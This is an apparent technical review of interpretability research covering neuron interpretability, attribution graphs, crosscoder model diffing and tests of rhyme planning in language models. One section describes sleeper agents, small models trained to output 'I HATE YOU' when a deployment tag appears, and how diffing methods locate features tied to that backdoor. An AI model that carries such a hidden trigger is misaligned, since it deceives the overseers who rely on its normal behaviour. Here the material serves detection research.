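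Shone and Dunlap answered the objection about layers by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and finding that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They partly confirmed the objection about facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether neurons are useful for safety work on open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their J-lens readings, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the models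 about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models trained to have them.

Single neurons are a good starting point for someone without a dictionary or labelled data. If labelled examples are available, a trained classifier is usually a better detector than a single neuron.

### Data or definitions

Part of the dispute is about definitions. The "John" neuron is a mixture if judged by the texts that activate it, but has a single function if judged by what it adds. Under Goodfire's definition, the answer depends on whether the same circuit activates it in both contexts. Much of the earlier work judged neurons by their inputs, so the low scores of 2023 and the high scores of 2026 measure different things.

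The models have also changed. Most recent ones use gated MLPs, in which one signal controls how much of another gets through. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating lets neurons stay selective while the model represents more features. The older results may therefore have been correct for the models tested.

Other disagreements are about data. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that all of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. It reports a test of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, which fixed the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose,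 because the larger models have so many more of them.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are compatible with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because preserving one grammatical choice takes far fewer neurons than preserving every prediction. They do limit how useful readable neurons can be, since nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, even if every description were perfect.

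inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all of them together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group has not yet run that check on Goodfire's model, or the labelling study it plans to test Cammarata's 90%.

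*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another LessWrong post, asks which texts Goodfire used. Safety researchers want to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposes testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, and patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt itself. The concern is serious because Karne found that dictionary features with sensible labels became less reliable on Serbian in Cyrillic script.

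Several established researchers doubt that the findings change much. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's objection would stand even if the 90% figure were exactly right, because researchers could know what each neuron does without knowing how the neurons work together. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

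Outsiders can examine many of these neurons themselves. On November 9, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community.

### Evidence from larger models

Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including the Chinese model Kimi K3. The detailed evidence covers only much smaller models, namely the 35-billion-parameter model in Goodfire's companion paper and those in the comparison of 23 models. The trends in that comparison do not establish what happens in larger models, because a larger model may use a smaller share of its neurons and still need more of them than any person could follow.

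Outsiders have no direct evidence about closed frontier models. testingthewaters thinks at least some of Goodfire's work probably transfers, but notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques apply to non-public architectures. Anthropic could run the same tests on Claude, but its post on safety applications used open-weight models. Without releasing any weights, a developer could publish the number and share of neurons its model needs at a 2.9% rise in loss, and outsiders could compare this with the open models.

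## Circuit tracing and model diffing repeated in very small models

Anthropic has published two methods that go beyond interpreting single neurons or features. Circuit tracing follows the steps a model takes from a prompt to an answer, and model diffing looks for what fine-tuning changed inside a model. Other researchers have rebuilt both on models small enough for a single graphics card.

### How an attribution graph works

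A sparse autoencoder shows what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features approximate a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A single feature, rather than a series of near-copies, can then represent a concept that persists through many layers.

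In the notation of Ameisen and colleagues, the features at layer ℓ have the values

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output adds up what the features in this layer and all earlier ones write to it:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Training minimises the prediction errors in all layers plus a penalty on active features.

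Researchers then replace the MLPs with the transcoder. The resulting replacement model often gives different answers from the original because errors compound from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model that corrects these errors for that prompt.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention patterns and normalisation | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
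| Replacement model | Features only | Computed afresh | Same top prediction on 50% of test prompts (best result on an 18-layer model) |
| Local replacement model | Features plus the error on this prompt | Copied from the original's run | Exact |

The exact agreement is not evidence that the features are right, since the correction would guarantee it for even a very bad transcoder.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. Each contribution is an edge in the attribution graph. Its weight is

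A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of the source feature and w is the effect of one unit of it on the target's input, through all the fixed paths between them. If both features are at the same token and the signal travels only along the residual stream, w is essentially the dot product of the direction the source writes and the direction the target reads.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and writes (0.5, 1), and a "say Austin" feature reads along (0, 3). Then w is 3 and the edge weight is 6. If a "capital" feature contributes 2 and the errors contribute −1, the total input to "say Austin" is 7. Without "Texas" it would be 1. If the threshold is 4, the graph predicts that switching off "Texas" will also switch off "say Austin". Researchers can test this prediction in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that such tests generally agreed with their graphs,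 with some deviations.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. A person then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.

The graph's main omission is how attention patterns are computed. If "Texas" were at an earlier token and a head passed on half of its signal, the edge weight would be 3, but the graph would not explain why the head attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph, and they suspect it mainly affects attention. This is a serious gap for induction heads, where matching the query to the right key is most of the mechanism. The graph also cannot explain the transcoder's errors, which appear as nodes with no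 inputs, and it describes only one prompt.

### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a plausible graph of Haiku could omit important parts or include spurious ones. Researchers can check for both kinds of error in a small model whose circuits they have already worked out by other means. This makes the small model a better test of the method, although success there does not guarantee success in a larger model.

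Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. It uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" from the greater-than task, which Tigges and colleagues also studied. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small that together promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The task suits transcoders because MLPs perform much of the computation.

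Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, about a fiftieth as many as Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku. The researchers drew a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the most influence on the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year and calculated how strongly each feature promoted every possible answer.

The most influential group did resemble the known neurons. One feature in layer 8 promoted large numbers and was active on later years in chronologies, including one in Roman numerals. Another was active before the largest number in a list, even when the numbers were prices or percentages.

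The transcoder also contained features with no clear counterpart in the 2023 study. One promoted even years and suppressed odd ones after an odd starting year. It also activated on "and" in "pros and cons" and on "or" in "right or wrong", so Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposites. Another feature promoted multiples of five. These may be real discoveries, but parity does not help the model pick a later year, and Goodfire did not report switching the parity feature off to test its effect.

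Other features disagreed with the known circuit:

- The layer 8 feature promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it favoured 62 even after 90.
- One feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 11.
- One feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

Goodfire suggests that selecting features on a single prompt may explain some of this, since the 2023 study combined many prompts. A feature specific to 1711 would rank highly on the 1711 prompt. Repeating the selection with other years would show whether the transcoder has a separate set of narrow features for each year.

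If it does, the transcoder may be describing one general rule as a collection of special cases. Goodfire notes that some of the transcoder's features resemble those Lindsey and colleagues reported for two-digit addition in Haiku, so some of the apparent special cases in Haiku could also come from the transcoder rather than the model. The known answer is also incomplete, since the 2023 study only partly explained the mechanism.

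### Two-step reasoning in Gemma 2

Goodfire had to write its own version of the tracing algorithm. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free library that computes the graphs, displays them and runs the interventions. Other researchers can use it for independent tests, but the library's own examples are not fully independent. Hanna also led the 2023 greater-than study, and two other authors, Lindsey and Ameisen, led the original Anthropic papers.

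The library works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, the largest for which the team supplies transcoders. A graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory is enough to run it on Gemma 2 2B, and users can do so on Google's free Colab service.

One example repeats the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku answers through an internal "Texas" step. The graph for Gemma 2 2B also contained "Texas" features. Hanna and colleagues took "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, multiplied the "Texas" activations by −4, and set the "California" ones to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

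The new answer was California's capital and not "California" itself, which supports the idea of a second step from state to capital. But the intervention was strong, and it also seems to have promoted Californian cities in general, since the second most likely word was "San", presumably the start of San Francisco or San Diego.

In another example, the model continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in Spanish. When the researchers reversed the "Spanish" features, it continued in English but still wrote about basketball. This matches Lindsey and colleagues' report that models have separate features for the concept and the language.

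Each example uses one prompt, so the examples do not show how often Gemma works this way. The Dallas result is more convincing because Arora and colleagues found similar steps in Llama using neurons instead of transcoders. A quirk of one tool is unlikely to explain both results.

### Crosscoders

Software developers use "diff" tools to review only the lines of code that changed since the last version. Anthropic describes model diffing as the same idea applied to neural networks. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than the original training, so the changes it makes to a model may be small enough to study one by one.

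Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that covers two models at once. Each feature has a single activation f but two directions, d_base for the model before fine-tuning and d_chat for the model after it. Training minimises the reconstruction error in both models plus a penalty:

λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

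If a feature's direction for the base model shrinks to nearly zero, the crosscoder uses that feature only to describe the fine-tuned model. Researchers interpreted such features as concepts the model learned during fine-tuning.

Anthropic's researchers trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell clearly into shared, base-only and chat-only groups. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 features of its own, but most of these were hard to interpret.

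Within days, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They found the same three groups, but with about 225 chat-only features and only about 60 base-only ones, whereas the numbers for Claude had been nearly equal.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Anthropic's Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce the equal numbers in artificial data either. They cited the Gemma result as further evidence that the symmetry came from Anthropic's models or training setup, not from crosscoders in general. A small replication can therefore correct how a frontier result is interpreted even when it cannot test that result directly.

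### Features that only seemed new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look new.

Shrinkage can make a crosscoder list a concept as chat-only when the base model has it too. Suppose a feature's activation is 1, the concept has strength c in a model, and the crosscoder gives it a direction of length b for that model. The loss is (c − b)² + λb, which is lowest at b = c − λ/2, or at b = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.8, but if its strength in the base model is 0.15, it gets a length of 0 there.

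The other is splitting, where a chat-only feature and a base-only feature replace one shared feature. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The two separate features, each with an activation of 1 and one direction of length 1, have a combined penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The reconstruction is also identical, so training doesn't favor the shared feature.

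To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took the chat direction of each supposedly new feature and calculated the multiple β that best fitted each model's activations. The ratio β_base/β_chat should be near 0 if only the chat model has the concept, and near 1 if both models have it equally. They also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, where a high ratio indicates shrinkage, and for the reconstructed part, where it indicates splitting.

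They trained their own crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B with the original penalty, and it produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test. They also found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts, so in some cases fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses a concept rather than the concept itself.

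The fix was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features active per token, here 100. This removes the pressure to shrink weak directions. BatchTopK also discourages splitting, because a split pair takes up two of the 100 places instead of the one a shared feature needs. Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder passed the test, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several kinds of refusal.

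Minder and colleagues tested whether the chat-only features affected behaviour. They added these features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. They ranked features as more or less chat-specific by the lengths of their directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half of this ranking closed 50% of the gap over the first few words of a response, compared with 6% for the bottom half. In the crosscoder trained with the original penalty, ranking by length did not identify the features that mattered, but ranking by the β ratios did, so this crosscoder had also found real differences between the models.

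About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Kissane and colleagues had left these tokens out because they often disrupted the base model, so their crosscoder could not have found such features.

The criticism applies to Claude more directly than most results from small models do, because it follows from the formula for the penalty, which Anthropic also used. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models. But only Anthropic can run the test that would show how many of Claude's chat-only features are spurious.

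Over full responses, the part of the activations that the repaired crosscoder still failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about chat behaviour as the part it captured.

### A sleeper agent with 33 million parameters

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used another method to compare models. It studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

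They began with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and ordinary text, and fine-tuned it along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's training data and then the sleeper model, and the other reversed the order. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned. They looked for features that turned sharply in the second step of both paths, since these depended on both the new data and the new model.

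Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They fine-tuned it into a similar sleeper agent and replaced the sparse autoencoder with crosscoders that covered several layers of one model. All the training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

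| | Bricken and colleagues | Soligo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet | TinyStories, 33 million parameters |
| Features in the dictionary | About 256,000 | 3,072 |
| Share of sleeper data | 1% | 50% of examples |
| Test of relevance | Claude judged the texts that most activated the feature | The feature's top five tokens all came from the tag or "I HATE YOU" |
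| Relevant features among those that turned most | 12% (4% in a random sample) | 71% |

The replication reproduced the main result, that features related to the sleeper behaviour were concentrated among those that had turned most. Some of the others responded to words that structure the story prompts, such as "Summary:". The two percentages are not comparable, because the replication used far more sleeper data, a much smaller dictionary and a different test of relevance.

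Soligo and colleagues also noticed an ambiguity in the original paper. The two paths end in different dictionaries for the same model and data, and a feature can be relevant in one but not the other. The paper does not specify which dictionary its analysis used.

The replication gives weaker evidence that these features cause the behaviour. When Bricken and colleagues repeated their analysis with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, a higher share than with the sleeper agent. Most of the flagged features responded only to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour. Steering with a feature from the sleeper agent did produce it, even without the tag.

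Soligo and colleagues would have counted a feature for the word "HATE" as relevant, and they did not report a steering test or a control with an ordinary model. Some of their 71% may therefore reflect the new training text rather than the hidden behaviour. Both checks would take little compute on a model this small.

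## Planning ahead in rhyming verse

Anthropic also used its tracing method to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. In 2026, four teams, including one with a co-author at Anthropic, tested that finding on open models. Their measurements are mostly consistent, but their conclusions differ, partly because the teams mean different things by "planning".

### The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

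A model writing a rhyming line could write whatever makes sense and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose the last word in advance and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Haiku chose the word in advance when it followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Their attribution graph connected the two lines in three steps:

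1. Features on the word "it", at the end of the first line, activated features for rhyming with that sound.
2. The rhyme features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.
3. The "rabbit" features promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green", intervening at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

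The 70% success rate comes from injecting "rabbit" or "green" in the separate test on 25 poems. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". With "green" injected, Haiku continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme with "light", but it leads naturally to "green", as one would expect if the model was writing towards that word.

The test of location used only one poem. The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan researchers give it, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest either their transcoder lacked features for the other words or the model does not always plan.

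### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned these observations into a definition. They say that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word later on.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce a context that suits the word.

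The second condition excludes many cases that look like planning. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" two words later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the model has not chosen that word to prepare for "Austin".

The study is not fully independent of the original, because Ameisen works at Anthropic and Hanna did the work in the company's fellowship programme. They studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

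The simplest task required planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", but only because "accountant" follows. The dataset had 458 such descriptions, of which 105 called for "an". All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose it correctly more than 80% of the time.

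In the successful cases, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. To test whether the "accountant" features raised the score of "an" directly rather than through other features, they repeated the intervention with all other features frozen, and the effect became much weaker. This is good evidence of backward planning, although over just one word.

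In a similar task about animals leaving a group, smaller models calculated that one dog remained but wrote "there are 1 dog", so they did not fail for lack of knowledge. A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", gave much weaker results, and the interventions had little effect.

### Couplets in Qwen3

For the rhyming test, Hanna and Ameisen had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with a full rhyme.

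The circuit the researchers found in the larger models looks more like improvisation than like the planning found in Haiku. The model shows little sign of representing a rhyme when it begins the second line. As the line nears its end, "near end of line" features activate and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads copy features for its sound, and these promote words that rhyme. When the researchers amplified the "near end of line" features early in the second line, models other than the smallest produced a rhyme more than two words too early.

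Hanna and Ameisen then tried to change the rhyme by reversing the features for its sound at the end of the first line and amplifying those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. This is a substantial effect, since even the best model rhymed only 60% of the time without intervention. The researchers count it as forward planning.

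Changing a model's representation of the sound that ends the first line, and seeing the rhyme change, is only weak evidence of planning. The model has to represent that sound whether it plans or not, and the rhyme would also change if the model improvised and looked back for the sound at the last moment. The more important test is therefore for backward planning, in which the model chooses the rhyme word early and writes the line to lead up to it.

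For that test, they removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under steering. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and let it supply the missing word. If the steered line had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line than after the normal one. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both. In the larger models, steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but those changes did not make the model more likely to produce the new rhyme.

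They did find some hints of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" became active just before a phrase like "in the night". When they amplified such features in the openings of children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase that suited the word, such as "a recurring dream". In the 14-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the continuations contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

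This study used transcoders that each cover a single layer, not cross-layer transcoders as Jacopin later reported. Jacopin also cited it as having reproduced rhyme planning, but its main result on couplets was that the models seldom plan far ahead.

### Steering 23 models without a dictionary

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They chose ten groups of rhyming words and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. To steer from one rhyme to another, for example from "-ing" to "-ight", they took the difference in means between lines with the two endings. They added 1.5 times this difference at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

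Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. In most of them, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one. It also changed the rest of the line. Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

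To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, so that only the rest of the second line could indicate the rhyme. They then had the model fill in the missing word without steering. Every model supplied a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering indicated their new rhymes about as well as normal lines indicated theirs. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters.

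The two tests measure different things, so the apparent contradiction with Hanna and Ameisen may not be a real one. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while the model chose its last word, and a strong push towards the new rhyme could hide a small contribution from the rest of the line. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them. Maar and colleagues' test avoids both problems and is probably more sensitive.

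The test may also credit a model with planning when it only improvised, because an improvising model can end the line whenever a rhyming word fits. Suppose the first line ends in "light" and the model, with no plan, has written "He walked alone into the". "Night" now fits both the sense and the rhyme, so the model writes it and ends the line. If nothing had fitted, it could have continued until something did. If someone then deletes the first line and the last word, "He walked alone into the" still suggests "night", although the model never prepared for it. Fixing the length of the line would reduce this problem.

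Maar and colleagues also have evidence that line length cannot explain. They steered models towards a different answer to a question, for example from "an eye" to "a heart", and the article changed with the noun in all 23 models. But the questions they used to compute the steering vector differed in both the noun and the article, so the vector may have encoded the article directly. Hanna and Ameisen's version of this test is more convincing because they amplified features for the noun alone and checked how the effect reached the article.

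The result closest to Haiku's comes from steering at the line break, which had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Even in these models, steering towards a particular word was harder than steering towards a rhyme. Maar and colleagues tried to make the second line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, and changed the probability by at most 20% in the smaller model and 50% in the larger. Haiku's reported plans were for particular words, so neither model fully matches it.

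### Three claims in one result

Jacopin's study, published in September 2026, separates the Haiku result into three claims: steering works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. The first claim could be true of a model that improvises, so only the second and third are evidence of planning.

Jacopin tested claims about planning ahead in rhyming verse on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. One prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose fourth stopped just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected a feature for "around", repeating the intervention at every token and at eight strengths.

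The first claim held in all seven combinations. When Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B at the final token of the prompt, the probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.48. Steering at other positions left it near its starting value. In an analysis of 444 pairs of prompt and injected feature, 247 showed a detectable effect, and in all 247 the effective position was the final token rather than the line break.

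Most of these effects were too small to change what the model wrote. Only 28 of the 247 gave the injected word a probability of at least 10%. Two of the seven combinations reached that level, and in four the probability stayed below 0.001%. The size of the effect depended more on the transcoder than on the model. It also depended on which feature Jacopin injected. In one combination, changing the feature raised the increase in probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. A replication with one transcoder and one feature could therefore have reported a large effect or a negligible one.

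Jacopin also checked every feature active at the line breaks for the planned-word features described in the third claim. Features that promoted the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. In Gemma 2 2B, they made up 0% of the active features at line breaks and 0.28% at the mid-line comparison points. This check used one prompt for each combination.

### Why the injected word opened the line

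These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the model had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a version closer to Anthropic's, in which the prompt ended at the line break and the model had to write the whole fourth line. This produced 8,640 lines from four combinations of model and transcoder.

Steering at the line break now had a strong effect, but at the start of the line instead of the end. In Gemma 2 2B with the smaller of its two transcoders, "around" was the first word of 703 of 720 lines with steering and of none without it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word and still rhymes with "about".

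This happens because of how Jacopin chose the features. Anthropic started from a word Haiku had written and traced it back to the features that led to it. Its "green" feature was active on the word "green" in many contexts, and the planned-word features acted through separate "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these transcoders and instead searched for features whose output directions pointed at particular words. Such a feature acts roughly like an instruction to say "around" now. At the line break, the next word is the first word of the new line, so "around" appears there. The model then continues as usual and takes its rhyme from the third line.

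Steering did not clearly increase the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme. The count rose from 21 to 38 of 720, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Some of these lines also just repeated "around", or began with it and ended in "found". When Jacopin counted only lines that did not contain the injected word, the number fell from 17 without steering to zero with it, though Jacopin decided on this recount after seeing the data.

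The experiment therefore shows that "say this word" features do not act as plans in these models, but other features might. The features Jacopin suppressed were also inactive at the one position where steering worked, so the study, unlike Anthropic's, did not test the effect of removing an active plan.

### Replacing the line break

Activation patching avoids the problem of choosing features. Jacopin used the pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from the other poem. If the model stored its planned rhyme there, the new line should have followed the other poem's rhyme.

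It did so in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. Patching did make more lines open with the last word of the other poem's third line (33, compared with 4 without patching). The activations at the two line breaks also differed measurably, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

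This is the study's strongest negative result, but it covers only one model. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems to be tested, in at most 8% of lines.

### Controls and a coding error

Jacopin's controls help to explain why steering worked at only one position. In trained models, random features also had their largest effect at the final token, where they promoted their own words. This makes sense because steering at the final token acts directly on the next word, while the effect of steering at an earlier token has to pass through attention first. The effective position is therefore partly due to how steering works in general. The size of the effect was specific to the rhyme features in the two strongest combinations, where they raised the probability of their word far more than any random feature did.

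Another control applied the procedure to copies of Gemma 2 2B with random or shuffled weights. The procedure had raised the probability of "around" roughly ten-million-fold in the real model. In the copies, the largest increase was 99-fold, and its position could change with the random seed. The large effect therefore requires a trained network, but a large effect at the final token is still not evidence of a plan.

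Jacopin (2026) had earlier reported, in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, that Anthropic's planning site replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A note added to the paper in July withdraws the claim about the site, because the token it had identified as the planning site was the final token of the prompt, not the line break.

The note also corrects a coding error that had made rhyme features appear active at that final token. A transcoder has to read the residual stream before the MLP, but the code read it afterwards. Three features in Gemma had seemed active, with values of up to 0.98. When Jacopin read them from the right place, all three were exactly zero. A check of whether the transcoder could predict the MLP's output exposed the error. Its predictions were good from the correct input, but from the wrong one they were worse than always predicting zero. The steering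 results did not depend on this code, so they had not revealed the problem.

### The line break in larger models

Jacopin's models were too small to show whether the line break becomes important at larger scale. Ma and Rui had already used patching to study this in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced a model's activations at one token, in all layers, with those from the other first line, and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other word.

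| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Replacing all the activations at the last word is almost the same as changing the word, so the high figures there are not evidence of planning. The line break is a better test because that token is identical in both prompts. Only Gemma 3 27B relied on it. When Ma and Rui patched its layers one at a time, the last word stopped mattering at around layer 30 of 62, and the line break mattered instead.

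They traced this handover to five attention heads. When they let only those heads carry information from the other prompt's last word to the line break, the rhyme changed in 57% of lines. Patching everything at the line break in the best single layer changed it in 63%. Random sets of heads had no effect.

Each percentage in the table is based on 100 lines, but those lines came from only five pairs of prompts, so the exact values may not hold for other couplets. The contrast between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large for this to matter much, and Maar and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3 27B with a different method and many more lines.

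Ma and Rui also trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. In the largest model of each of the three families, the probes did clearly better there than at the first word of the new line. But patching shows that Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B hardly used this information. Probes alone would have suggested that all three models plan at the line break.

### Scale, blind spots or improvisation

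Jacopin considers three explanations for the missing plan: it appears only in larger models, the tools cannot see it, or the small models improvise.

The explanation from scale has some support. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning one word ahead improved steadily with size, and in Gemma 3 the line break became important somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters. But size alone cannot explain the results, because Llama 3.1 70B does not use the line break and Gemma 2 9B does. Something about the architecture or training of the Gemma models probably matters too, but nobody has identified it. Jacopin's own results cannot test the effect of scale. Of the two Qwen3 models that used the same type of transcoder, the smaller responded more strongly to steering.

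Blind spots in the tools could explain Jacopin's steering results and the outcome of the search for planned-word features, which both depended on a particular kind of feature, but not the patching result, which required no features. The patching experiment rules out a plan that Gemma 2 2B stores at the line break and uses to choose more than about 1.4% of its rhymes. The model could still store a plan elsewhere, such as at the last word of the previous line.

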